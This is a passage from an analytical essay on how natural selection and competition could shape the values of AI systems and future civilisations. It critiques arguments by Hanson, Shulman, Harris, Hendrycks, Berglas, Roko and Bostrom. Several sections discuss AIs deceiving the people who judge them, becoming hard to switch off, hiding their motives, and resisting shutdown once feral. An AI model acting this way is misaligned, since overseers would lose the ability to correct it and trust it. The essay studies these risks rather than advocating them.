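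That gap is a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. If the probes travel at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians could cancel the Locusts' advantage over ten billion years by launching four days earlier. Shulman notes that chance factors, such as the distances between stars or collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

Compounding makes a 1% disadvantage fatal but has almost no effect at this scale. If the probes stop to build new ones every 10 light-years, there are a billion generations. If the Eudaimonians grow more slowly by a trillionth in each, the final ratio between the two types is about 1.001, so a Eudaimonian share that started at 50% falls to 49.975%. Reaching a ratio of 21,000 would take about ten trillion generations.

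Shulman's figure is a guess. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the ratio would be about 2.7 and the Eudaimonians would keep 27%. If it were ten thousand times higher, the ratio would be about 22,000 and they would keep practically nothing. The second result probably understates their share, because colonists can fill only the space they reach and so can't keep multiplying at a constant rate.

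The argument therefore needs a limit on the number of generations, as Shulman recognises. If resources extended forever, any penalty would eventually be too large. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster probes would have surrounded them. In the actual universe, distant galaxies are receding so quickly that only those within some billions of light-years are reachable.

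Hanson agreed in the comments that a group could keep a large part of the final resources if it competed as aggressively as the rest and enjoyed only those places too far behind the frontier to affect it. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

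Hanson's message about foresight gives a reason to think such patience could evolve too. A parent's gene has a 50% chance of being in any given child, so selection on genes favours a sacrifice for a child only if the child gains at least twice what the parent gives up. He compared this with a meme, a piece of culture such as a belief or a tune that spreads from mind to mind. If a meme had only a 10% chance of reaching a given future host, the gain would have to be at least ten times the sacrifice. A program that copies itself whole is certain to be in each copy, so by this reasoning any gain larger than the sacrifice is enough.

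Another commenter doubted that the Eudaimonians could ever safely start to enjoy themselves. If captured star systems are hard to defend, all their resources might have to go into defence for as long as rivals exist. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attack difficult. The need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years, but the owners could still use up the energy quickly.

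His argument protects only values that can be satisfied later. A civilisation that diverted 1% of its growth to concerts and leisure during the expansion would lose to one that did not, and love between parents and children is difficult to postpone until the expansion ends. Selection favours patience here, as it did among Blume and Easley's investors. Patient agents who want descendants, happiness or opera would all behave alike for ten billion years, so selection would have almost no differences to act on.

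### Programs that design their own successors

Redesign is a larger source of change than copying errors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) examines how selection works when each AI designs the next. Mutations to DNA are small and random, and later mutations can roughly reverse them. But an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, and a series of redesigns would almost never lead back to an earlier program.

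Harris therefore places the possible programs on an endlessly branching tree that lineages can only move along in one direction. Each program n has a fitness fₙ, the amount of computing power that people allocate to its successors. It designs program m with probability Qₘₙ. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n at step t, then

yₘ(t + 1) = Qₘ₁f₁y₁(t) + Qₘ₂f₂y₂(t) + …

People choose the fitness values in this model, but the programs themselves determine what they design.

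A program's immediate fitness is a poor guide to how its line will grow. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1, while B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten steps, A's line is 3 times its original size and B's is 512 times. Harris measures long-run growth with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the total size of a program's line after s steps, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. Like the long-run growth rate of the desert seeds, it is a geometric mean over generations, here of the average fitness within the line.

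A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5. The next redesign raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after by 0.125, and so on. The first program's exponent is 2, which fitness approaches but never reaches. A line that begins with the worse successor can never get above 1, so its share of the population shrinks towards zero. Any later redesign that lowers fitness also lowers the exponent, and eventually nearly all of the population belongs to the line in which every redesign was an improvement.

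Without further assumptions, however, average fitness need not rise. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero, because there is no better successor to select. Harris thinks it would be odd for an intelligent system to do this, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

Fitness does reach its maximum under a condition that Harris calls η-locking, as long as fitness has an upper limit. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. At least a tenth of the successors of an unlocked program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, so its unlocked line multiplies by at most 1.8 per step, while the locked copies multiply by 2. Eventually,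 almost the whole population consists of locked programs with a fitness close to 2.

A weaker condition is not enough. If each program has only a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the model guarantees a long-run growth rate of just 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

These results make Hanson's phrase "sufficient further evolution" look too simple. More generations help only if lineages keep their gains, which they do here by making copies that never change again. These locked copies also keep their values. For example, people might allocate computing power to programs for solving mathematical problems. If a locked program with the highest fitness solves them because it enjoys mathematics, all its copies will keep enjoying it too. The theorem shows that fitness converges on a level, but programs with very different goals could share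 that level.

The model also does not reward mere persistence. A program that cannot design any successor has a fitness of zero, however long it runs. A locked program with a fitness of 1.5 will always have copies, but their share of the population shrinks toward zero if other programs have a fitness of 2.

Harris shows that people can reward deception by accident. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, up to 5 from real ability and up to 2 from deceiving the people who judge it. If the two evolve independently, a program reaches the highest total, 7, only with the maximum of both. Under η-locking, selection therefore maximises deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human judges.

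In the model, programs don't communicate, form alliances, borrow code from other lines or adjust their designs to what people and other programs do. They would need to do all of this in Hanson's environments, which are full of mobs and governments.

### Would artificial agents put their own survival first?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect selection to produce a desire for survival, not for descendants. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that unless people program AGIs correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

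Berglas makes the most sweeping case. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that every agent has one ultimate goal, to exist in a competitive world, and that all its other goals serve this one. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a brilliant machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. Berglas answers that a paperclip machine makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off, just as an apple tree makes apples because this gets people to look after it.

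Berglas then imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers that nobody controls anymore. A random error causes one to lose the paperclip goal and revert to the goal of existing. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI any other goal to balancing a pencil on its point, where it may stand for a long time but will not get up again once it falls.

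The paperclip example is circular. A machine that wanted to keep existing only so it could make paperclips would have no reason to do anything once it lost that goal. It could "revert" to wanting existence only if it already wanted existence for its own sake. The apple tree supports only the as-if reading, since a tree wants nothing. The other paperclip makers could also adopt the Eudaimonians' strategy and put off making paperclips until their rivals were no longer a threat, which would leave the mutant with almost no advantage.

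Berglas's description of these machines also makes it unclear what would have to keep existing. He expects them to consist of interchangeable components that they copy and exchange. In one of his stories, three AGIs called Alice, Bob and Carol share improvements until they start to merge into a single AGI. Elsewhere in the story, Bob and Carol defeat Alice but keep her game theory component. An Alice who valued only her own existence would have to decide whether this counted as surviving. Berglas says that AGIs would not need children, because their components reproduce by being copied. But selection would then favour the components that spread most, which makes his forecast closer to Hanson's than it sounds.

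Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more carefully, from Lewontin's three conditions. There will be many AI agents that differ from one another, new ones will resemble earlier ones because developers copy, adapt and imitate what works, and some will spread more than others. In his example, one AI is easy to switch off, and another is so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The owner is more likely to get rid of the first, so the second is more likely to be the model for later systems. Similarly, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and he expects it to do better.

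Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, but he defines selfishness by behaviour. A selfish agent tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, as a parasitic fluke does, whether or not it intends to. The lecture slides in *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) describe self-preservation as instrumentally useful for spreading information. His argument therefore supports the claim that agents will act as if they aim to spread their information, and does not require any AI to value survival for its own sake. He also accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

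In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists routinely do. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since most do not try to hire ruthless employees. Harris's model partly meets Cowen's request because people control fitness in it. Its result on deception shows how selecting AIs that please people can go wrong.

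Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection by comparing AI with domestic animals. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces in the wild. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

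Who is right depends partly on how well developers can detect the traits they are selecting for. Suppose that being hard to switch off makes an AI system spread 5% more per generation. If developers find and discard 10% of the systems with this trait each generation, the number of such systems relative to others is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the trait dies out. If they find only 2%, the number is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and the trait spreads.

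An AI could lower the rate of detection by hiding its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to do so, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the case of a scheming AI, but Hendrycks's example of an AI that is inconvenient to remove requires no motives. A system can become hard to remove without anyone intending it, and its owner may not see this as a fault. Boudry and Friederich admit that breeders who knew nothing of genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They also point out that aeroplanes and nuclear reactors became safer despite commercial competition, because customers and regulators demanded it. They grant, however, that AI has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand.

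When Boudry and Friederich wrote, they could say that people fully controlled which AI systems got successors, and that GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 by itself. Harris wrote in April 2026 that AIs play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, while people still decide which programs receive computing power. Machines are thus taking over the design of variants before the selection among them, and Boudry and Friederich regard selection as more important.

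Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what might happen if people lost control of both. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money would have gone feral. After many generations they might well seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would govern very intelligent machines for long, since such machines could plan their own evolution. Even among feral programs, those that made more copies of themselves would soon outnumber one that cared only about keeping itself running, as they would the immortal but childless type.

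## Proposals to discard every value except survival

Hanson predicts what selection will do to our descendants' values, but he does not recommend that anyone adopt them today. Other writers have proposed making survival, or something close to it, the ultimate value, so that people or their machines would treat everything else as a means to it. Such a proposal needs more support than a forecast does, because its proponents have to give people who love music or their children a reason to stop valuing them for their own sake.

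### Four proposals

*Evolutionary Values*, which Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin wrote in 1993 and revised in 2001, makes the mildest proposal. It was part of Principia Cybernetica Web, a project to build a philosophy on evolution and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They take survival "in the most general sense" as the primary value, and to allow for reproduction they broaden it to fitness, the probability that our genes or memes will still exist in future generations. They infer from Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which rivals never stop improving, that survival requires constant innovation and that the ultimate good is for evolution itself to continue.

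People can keep love and curiosity under this proposal. Principia Cybernetica Web counts both as instances of fitness, because selection built them into us, and treats happiness as a sign that our evolutionary needs are being met. Survival takes priority only when it conflicts with happiness. Its example is a world in which everyone is blissful on opioid drugs but the bliss cannot last. That case is easy, since a utilitarian who counts future happiness would also reject the drugs. In a harder case, humanity must choose between a happy way of life that gives it a 99% chance of lasting another million years and a joyless one that gives it a 99.1% chance. If survival is the primary value, the joyless life is better.

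Richard Hollerith went further with "goal system zero", a set of aims for a superintelligent machine that he had described by 2008. The machine would make the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust, probably by sending other machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would also keep improving its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. People and their pleasures would matter only as far as they helped with these aims. This differs slightly from valuing survival alone because the machine also pursues knowledge, though it does so to serve the process.

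A blogger who wrote as Roko reached a similar list by a different argument. Roko noticed that agents with very different utility functions seem to find much the same things instrumentally valuable. Someone who wanted as many red-haired people as possible, or as many prayers to Zeus, would need progress in physics, engineering and economics. Progress requires knowledge and creativity, and Roko thought that creativity requires freedom and diversity. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would want these things for a while. He called them "universal instrumental values" and proposed that we adopt them as terminal values. Survival belongs on any such list, although Roko's own examples were more attractive.

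The fourth proposal, Tyler's *Handicapped Superintelligence*, is closer to a warning about plans to build machines that obey or depend on humans. Tyler compares such a machine to Superman, whose enemies in the second film attack him through his feelings for humans. Humans are poorly suited to space travel, so a civilisation that had to keep them around might stay on one planet until a large meteorite hit it. Tyler thinks that almost any departure from nature's utility function is a competitive weakness, and cites Hollerith's description of such departures as "moral contaminants". He does not say that we must remove them all, but he asks us to think carefully before we set the goals of superintelligent machines, because we might permanently damage our civilisation's values.

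These writers disagree about the ultimate goal, and Tyler's own candidate is entropy production. But their reasons overlap, and the same reasons could be used to argue for discarding every value except survival: other values lose in competition, they are accidents of our ancestry, survival helps with almost any goal, and nature itself aims at survival.

### Predicting the winner

Even if Tyler is right that a civilisation with values other than survival is at a disadvantage, and even if that disadvantage is large, it doesn't follow that the winner's values are better. Shulman's Eudaimonians suggest that the disadvantage can be tiny when a civilisation can postpone what it values.

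The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made this point in an 1893 lecture. He said that "fittest" sounds like "best", but what is fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. Nobody would call this an improvement merely because selection produced it. Huxley added that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and concluded that a society makes moral progress by resisting the process that produced it.

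In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the objection a more general form. If "good" meant "favoured by selection", it would be pointless to ask whether what selection favours is good, just as it is pointless to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Yet people who understand both terms disagree about the answer. Moore called the attempt to define goodness as some natural property the naturalistic fallacy. A well-known weakness of his argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. So Moore did not prove that goodness and evolutionary success are different, but he did show that anyone who equates them needs an argument beyond a prediction of what selection will favour.

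Principia Cybernetica Web tries to avoid the fallacy by granting that we cannot derive primary values from nature and requiring only that they be consistent with natural selection. This requirement is reasonable but weak. It might exclude a value that led everyone who held it to die childless, though even that value could spread through teaching, as monastic life has. It does not exclude love or music, which have lasted for thousands of generations. The next step, taking survival as the primary value, needs a further reason.

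The competition argument does have practical force for people who already hold other values, because those values will disappear if the people who hold them do. How much should they give up to avoid this? Let p be the probability that a civilisation survives if it keeps its values, and q the higher probability that it survives if it strips them away. Count survival with the values intact as 1, and let s be the worth of stripped survival, judged by the values the civilisation has now. It should strip only if

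q × s > p.

If the chance of survival is 60% with the values kept (p) and 90% with them stripped (q), stripping is worthwhile only if the stripped civilisation would be worth more than two thirds as much as the present one (s). Someone who thinks it would be worth a tenth as much should keep the values, because stripping them has an expected worth of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.6 for keeping them. Keeping them would still be slightly better even if it cut the chance of survival to 10%. Only someone who already thought that survival was most of what mattered would accept Tyler's warning as a reason to strip them.

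Giving up part of what one values can still be worthwhile. If a civilisation could raise its chance of survival from 60% to 80% by spending a tenth less on everything it enjoys, its expected value would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This reasoning, which also justifies buying insurance, supports spending more on defence until the extra safety is worth only as much as the enjoyment given up for it. That point usually comes well before all the enjoyment is gone.

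Tyler concedes that a single sufficiently powerful agent could steer development in almost any direction it chose, and that we are unlikely to meet another civilisation soon. His strongest concern is that the wrong goals could limit our civilisation's "ultimate future potential". But whether that potential is limited depends on what we want it for. Someone who hopes that our descendants will love one another or understand the universe can worry about losing the potential for those things, while a survival-maximiser would worry only about whether our descendants would still exist.

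### Accidents of ancestry

A different argument starts from the origins of our values. We like sugar, music and babies because of what happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Creatures with a different history would have liked other things. Its conclusion is that we should stop treating such tastes as evidence of what is worth wanting.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, so you are no longer justified in holding it.

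The argument about values has the same form. Its premises are that natural selection shaped our values and that selection does not track the truth about what is valuable. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that we have no reason to think that knowing such truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If selection favored whichever values led to more offspring, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those values to match the truth.

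The argument also counts against keeping survival. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of music, it discredits the wish to go on living at least as much, because the fear of death is one of the clearest products of selection. An animal that didn't care whether a leopard caught it left few descendants, whether or not its life had value.

Someone could reply that only some values are suspect. Dale and Saad call arguments against particular values local, and arguments against all values in a domain global. But in the local argument that bears most directly on survival, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values, which would make one's own survival one of the first values to discard. They argue that impartial concern for everyone's good is not undermined, because it is easy to explain by selection why people favour themselves and their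 kin, but harder to explain universal benevolence that way.

A defender of survival can instead try to exempt it by saying that survival is the criterion by which selection gave us our tastes, and so has a better standing than they do. But this replaces the debunking argument with the claim that whatever selection favours is good, which is already open to Moore's question. Survival is also not the criterion, since selection favours the salmon that dies and leaves more offspring.

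Accepting the global version gives us no reason to value survival or anything else. Dale and Saad argue that we can't avoid this by building a machine to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that criterion is itself a judgement about values, and a sufficiently ambitious debunking argument undermines it as well. The same applies to choosing survival because it seems like a neutral minimum, since a utility function with one term is no more neutral than one with twenty.

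Dale and Saad note that when the argument would discredit a very large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to doubt the argument than to give up those beliefs. Street's response was to reject the assumption that values have to match truths independent of anybody's attitudes. In her view, what is valuable depends on what valuing creatures care about and what follows from that. Similarly, nobody thinks table manners are mistaken because they would have been different if history had gone differently. If Street is right, an accidental origin does not count against love or music, and survival has no special position among the things we happen to value.

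### When a means becomes an end

Roko's argument, which does not depend on nature's authority, is that whatever else you want, you can usually get more of it if you are alive, well informed and rich in resources. At about the same time, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with many different goals would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to be off by 2100, or a parent who would risk death to save a child from a burning house, but the claim is plausible for most goals in most situations.

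Roko wanted to turn instrumental values, such as survival, into terminal ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in August 2008 that doing so loses the purpose that made them valuable. Driving a car is useful for buying chocolate, going to dinner parties and many other things, and nearly every intelligent agent has some reason to travel. By Roko's rule, we should therefore value driving for its own sake and drive around with no destination.

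Suppose chocolate has a utility of 10 for you, driving to the shop has a utility of −1, and there is an 80% chance that the shop has any chocolate. The trip is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Now suppose you notice how useful driving is and add a terminal value of 8 for it. The same trip is now worth 15, because you have counted the benefit of the chocolate twice. If you then hear the shop has sold out, the trip is still worth 8 − 1 = 7, so you set off anyway. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, remarks that people rarely make this mistake in practice. They don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone, but they get confused when they start to discuss goals in the abstract.

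Survival is a more tempting case than driving because it is useful for many more things, but the same reasoning applies. If a person wants to live to read, hear music and see her grandchildren grow up, then removing these aims removes her reasons for living, unless she also values life for its own sake. Many people do, but valuing it along with other things is quite different from valuing nothing else.

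Omohundro's reasoning also gives an agent a reason to refuse the change, because keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. A list of universal instrumental values should therefore include protecting one's present terminal values as well as survival. For a person who loves her friends, that would mean not letting anyone remove that love.

Roko's proposal appealed partly because it seemed objective. A list of goods that includes health, friendship and knowledge looks like a record of human preferences, whereas "most agents would want this as a means" looks like a fact about the universe. Yudkowsky agreed that the question of how many agents would do something has a definite answer, once somebody has decided how to count possible agents and classify actions. (Even then, no action would be universal, because for any action there is a possible mind that wants above all to avoid it.) But this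 does not set the proposal apart, because the question of how much health there is in a region also has a definite answer. So does the question of whether a heap contains a prime number of pebbles, which is all that Yudkowsky's imaginary Pebblesorters care about. They would reject a heap of 91, because 91 is 7 × 13.

Agents differ in whether the answer moves them to change their values. The Pebblesorters' arithmetic doesn't move us to change ours, and a paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its goal on learning that most agents find travel useful. Roko was moved because he already cared about universality. Yudkowsky called this a framework, and argued that Roko couldn't see it because he kept asking how common a goal was and never asked why that should matter. He thought the same of anyone who takes it as obvious that the correct morality is the one that helps you survive. Such a person is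 using one human value to judge all the others, rather than appealing to something more basic than human values.

Yudkowsky also suspected that Roko had chosen the list according to his other values. It included creativity and freedom but not driving, which passes the same test of usefulness. Attacking rivals might pass too, wherever the attacker would lose little by it. If Roko would have excluded these, he was using a standard other than usefulness.

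Roko later conceded the main point, that finding a universal system of values compelling is itself a preference, which one can reject like any other. Earlier in the discussion, he had said that he would not want anyone to give an AI his new theory as its goals because he thought it would be far too dangerous. He preferred that designers try to encode the values people already have.

### Agreement about power

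A commenter on Roko's blog had raised another problem. Suppose agent X wants as much suffering in the world as possible, and agent Y wants as much pleasure. Both would find energy, knowledge and weapons useful, but each would want agents like itself to have them. Each might prefer a world in which both were weak to one in which the other was strong.

Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. Read that way, the claim is true, but it no longer describes the agreement between agents that made it sound like a shared morality. Two farmers who both say "I need the water from this river" want incompatible things. If the river carries 100 units and each farmer can use all of them, they are in conflict because their instrumental values are similar, and valuing the water doesn't settle how to divide it.

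Survival has the same ambiguity. Two besieged armies may both put survival first, and each may regard the other's survival as the main threat. Turning "survival is useful to whoever has it" into a rule for everybody would require deciding whose survival counts and how much, and that decision would have to rest on other values, such as fairness or concern for the weak.

### Does nature want anything?

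Principia Cybernetica Web finds an implicit value in selection itself, which "entails a preference for certain states of affairs over others". This is true in one sense, as we could also say that a sieve prefers stones to sand because it keeps the stones. But nobody holds the preference in natural selection, and the engineer to whom Dawkins attributed the utility function of living things was imaginary. A cook who wants the sand has no reason to want the stones instead just because the sieve keeps them, and people likewise have no reason to value only survival just because selection favors it.

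Even a real designer's purpose would not settle what we should value. Suppose two farmers had a daughter because they wanted someone to take over the farm. Their purpose explains why she exists and perhaps why she is good with animals. She may feel some obligation to them, but she still has to decide whether farming is worth doing. Nature has a weaker claim on us than her parents have on her, because it has no wishes.

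In practice, Heylighen and his co-authors defer to nature only to a limited extent. They say that selection has so far optimised the fitness of genes, not of humanity as a whole, which is why people can be greedy, jealous and aggressive. They want culture to counteract these tendencies so that humanity can cooperate on problems such as global warming. They also suggest identifying good social values by finding which features of a society go with high average happiness, and report that the resulting list resembles the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

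These aims are sensible, but they fit poorly with the argument. If survival is the primary value because nature selects for it, then whatever nature selected for, including some greed, should have some authority. The choice to prefer humanity to the genes reflects concern for human beings. And if average happiness decides between two ways of organising society, then happiness has the role that the theory assigned to survival, even though a less happy society might last longer.

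### What would happen to curiosity and friendship

An agent that valued only survival would still need to learn about its surroundings and get on with its neighbours, so discarding its other values might change its behaviour very little at first. The difference would appear when learning and company no longer helped it survive.

A survival-maximiser would be curious only about things that might help to keep it alive. Suppose that a day spent exploring unknown country carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. On one day in a thousand, the explorer finds something, such as a spring or a medicinal plant, that lowers its lifetime risk of dying early by two percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, which is twice the risk, so a survival-maximiser explores. After a few years it has made most of the useful discoveries, and only one day in 10,000 produces another. The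 expected benefit falls to a fifth of the risk, and it stays at home. A curious person might also stop if the risk seemed too high, but she would be giving up something she valued, while the survival-maximiser would lose nothing.

Hollerith's machine would keep studying physics and cosmology for a long time, since almost any discovery about matter or energy could make it more secure. It would have much less reason to ask how a dead language sounded or why a joke was funny.

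Friendship changes in a similar way. Suppose a friend has a dangerous infection, and visiting him carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he recovers, his future help will lower the visitor's own risk of death by 3 in 100,000. A survival-maximiser visits if it thinks he has more than a one-in-three chance of recovery. If his chance is lower, it stays away, unless someone whose opinion affects its survival is watching. Most people would feel that a friend needed them more if he was likely to die.

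| Situation | Person who values curiosity and friendship | Survival-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| A new valley may contain a spring | Explores | Explores |
| The valley contains nothing useful | May explore anyway | Stays at home |
| A sick friend will probably recover | Visits | Visits |
| A sick friend is certain to die | Visits | Stays away |
| A stranger would be a slightly better ally | Keeps the friend | Replaces the friend |

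The two behave alike in the first and third rows, and most of an ordinary week may consist of such cases, so someone could know a survival-maximiser for years without noticing anything odd. But the friend has reason to care about the other rows even if they never come up, because they determine whether the survival-maximiser is his friend at all. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where he judges that a future would be worse if a hidden puppet master manipulated everyone, even if nobody ever knew. He concludes that he has many terminal values, including art, science, love and freedom, and that none of them strictly reduces to another.

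A survival-maximiser might even have a reason to give itself such values. Miller and colleagues described agents that can read one another's goals and look for allies who value loyalty for its own sake. A survival-maximiser among them with an 80% chance of survival would choose to become really attached to its allies if that raised the chance to 90%, and it would then no longer be a survival-maximiser. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed theories of this kind in 1984 and called them self-effacing, because following them can require us to stop believing them. Someone who adopted Hollerith's proposal and then met such allies might have to restore some of the values they had discarded.

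### Why prefer oneself to a rival?

People who want their own side to survive can usually say why. They may want their children to be safe, think their enemies are cruel, or hope someone will go on singing their songs. Each of these reasons depends on valuing something besides survival, so people who discarded every other value would lose all of them.

Suppose two machines, A and B, have discarded every value except survival, have the same knowledge, and are competing for one star. If A's utility function assigns 1 to its own existence and 0 to its end, A wants to win. That preference is consistent, and decision theory requires no further justification for it. But A can give no reason why it should win that B could not also give for itself. Anyone who discarded love because it was arbitrary and parochial would have kept the most parochial preference possible, one for a particular individual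 regardless of what it is like.

A more impartial goal would be for at least one agent of this kind to survive, no matter which. That removes the favouritism, but also most of the motive to compete. Suppose a fight between A and B has a 10% chance of destroying both, while B is certain to survive if A surrenders. With the impartial goal, A would surrender even if it were sure to win every fight that left a survivor. B, with the same goal, would have an equal reason to surrender to A, so they might toss a coin to decide which of them does. A goal of preserving "our kind of agent" or "our lineage" would fall somewhere in between, and would require A to specify which features or ancestors count.

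This is a problem for Tyler's warning about aliens. He fears that a civilisation with fewer contaminants will displace ours. Removing our own contaminants might prevent that, but then one stripped civilisation would have kept out another, and what people care about now would give them little reason to prefer either. An alien civilisation that still loved its young and played games might be a better successor than a version of ours that did neither.

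### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition eliminates values other than survival and nobody intervenes. In both, technology and intelligence keep advancing, so an observer who measured progress by complexity or output would see nothing wrong.

In one scenario, people move their minds into computers. They can then copy themselves, and buy or rent modules for particular mental tasks instead of using their own general abilities. A module for arithmetic or negotiation might work better than the part of the mind it replaced. As competition continues, people replace one mental function after another, until the most successful systems are collections of modules and no longer people. Such a society could contain structures far more intricate than anything today but no being whose welfare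 mattered.

In the other scenario, conscious beings remain but enjoyment disappears. People now spend time on humour, love, games, art, dancing, sport and conversation. Bostrom argues that these activities, or the capacities behind them, were adaptive in our past but may not stay so. In future, the fittest might be those who do unceasing, repetitive work to improve some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. Some of our more extravagant pleasures may have evolved as displays, since only a healthy and capable individual has effort to waste on them. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly or rely on a certificate, these displays would no longer serve a purpose.

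*Technology will destroy human nature*, a blog post by Kaj Sotala, compares the pressure to discard values to the selection that produced Spiegelman's monster. In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. He moved some of the RNA to a fresh tube at short intervals, which favoured the strands that copied fastest. Shorter strands copy faster, and after 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Sotala expects technology to loosen the constraints that have kept people recognisably human. He thinks people will then be tempted to get rid of whatever those constraints had made necessary, and that anyone who refuses may be outcompeted.

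The comparison is apt, but the stripped RNA strands depended on the test tube. They had lost the genes that a virus needs to infect bacteria, and could multiply only because Spiegelman supplied an enzyme they could no longer obtain for themselves. Outside the test tube, the original virus would have outcompeted them. An economy might likewise supply a stripped mind with everything it lacked, but the mind would then be efficient only while the economy stayed much the same. Hanson sees the same weakness in fixed habits.

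Bostrom does not claim either scenario is likely, and both depend on several assumptions. Minds must be easy to copy and edit, because ordinary human evolution would take thousands of years to produce the same result. Consciousness and pleasure must be unnecessary for the best work, or at least use more resources than their contribution justifies. Competition must last and be intense enough to eliminate small inefficiencies. Owners who care about other things must be unable either to live on what they already have or to postpone their enjoyment until it is safe.

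The assumption about pleasure is especially uncertain. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists considerations about whether digital copies of human minds would enjoy working all the time. Selection would probably favour copies that liked work, and the copies would be free of some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. If happiness makes them work harder, competition could preserve it, although they might enjoy nothing except work. We know even less about whether consciousness is needed for intelligence, since no accepted theory explains why some physical processes are conscious.

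If the assumptions hold, Bostrom thinks the only remedy may be to change what makes an agent fit. He calls agents that still value things like art and friendship eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. A society could favor them, for instance through taxes and subsidies. Suppose the number of eudaemonic agents stays constant while the others multiply by 1.02 a year. A yearly tax that takes 2% of the others' resources would reduce their growth factor to 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. Because this is just below 1, the eudaemonic agents would slowly become a larger share of the population, even without a subsidy.

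The tax has to apply everywhere. If one region refused to impose it, the number of joyless agents there would grow by 2% a year and multiply about 20,000-fold in 500 years. Bostrom therefore argues that the remedy requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or perhaps a machine. It would need to act before joyless agents became powerful enough to block it, and to distinguish a mind that enjoyed music from one that had learned to look as if it did.

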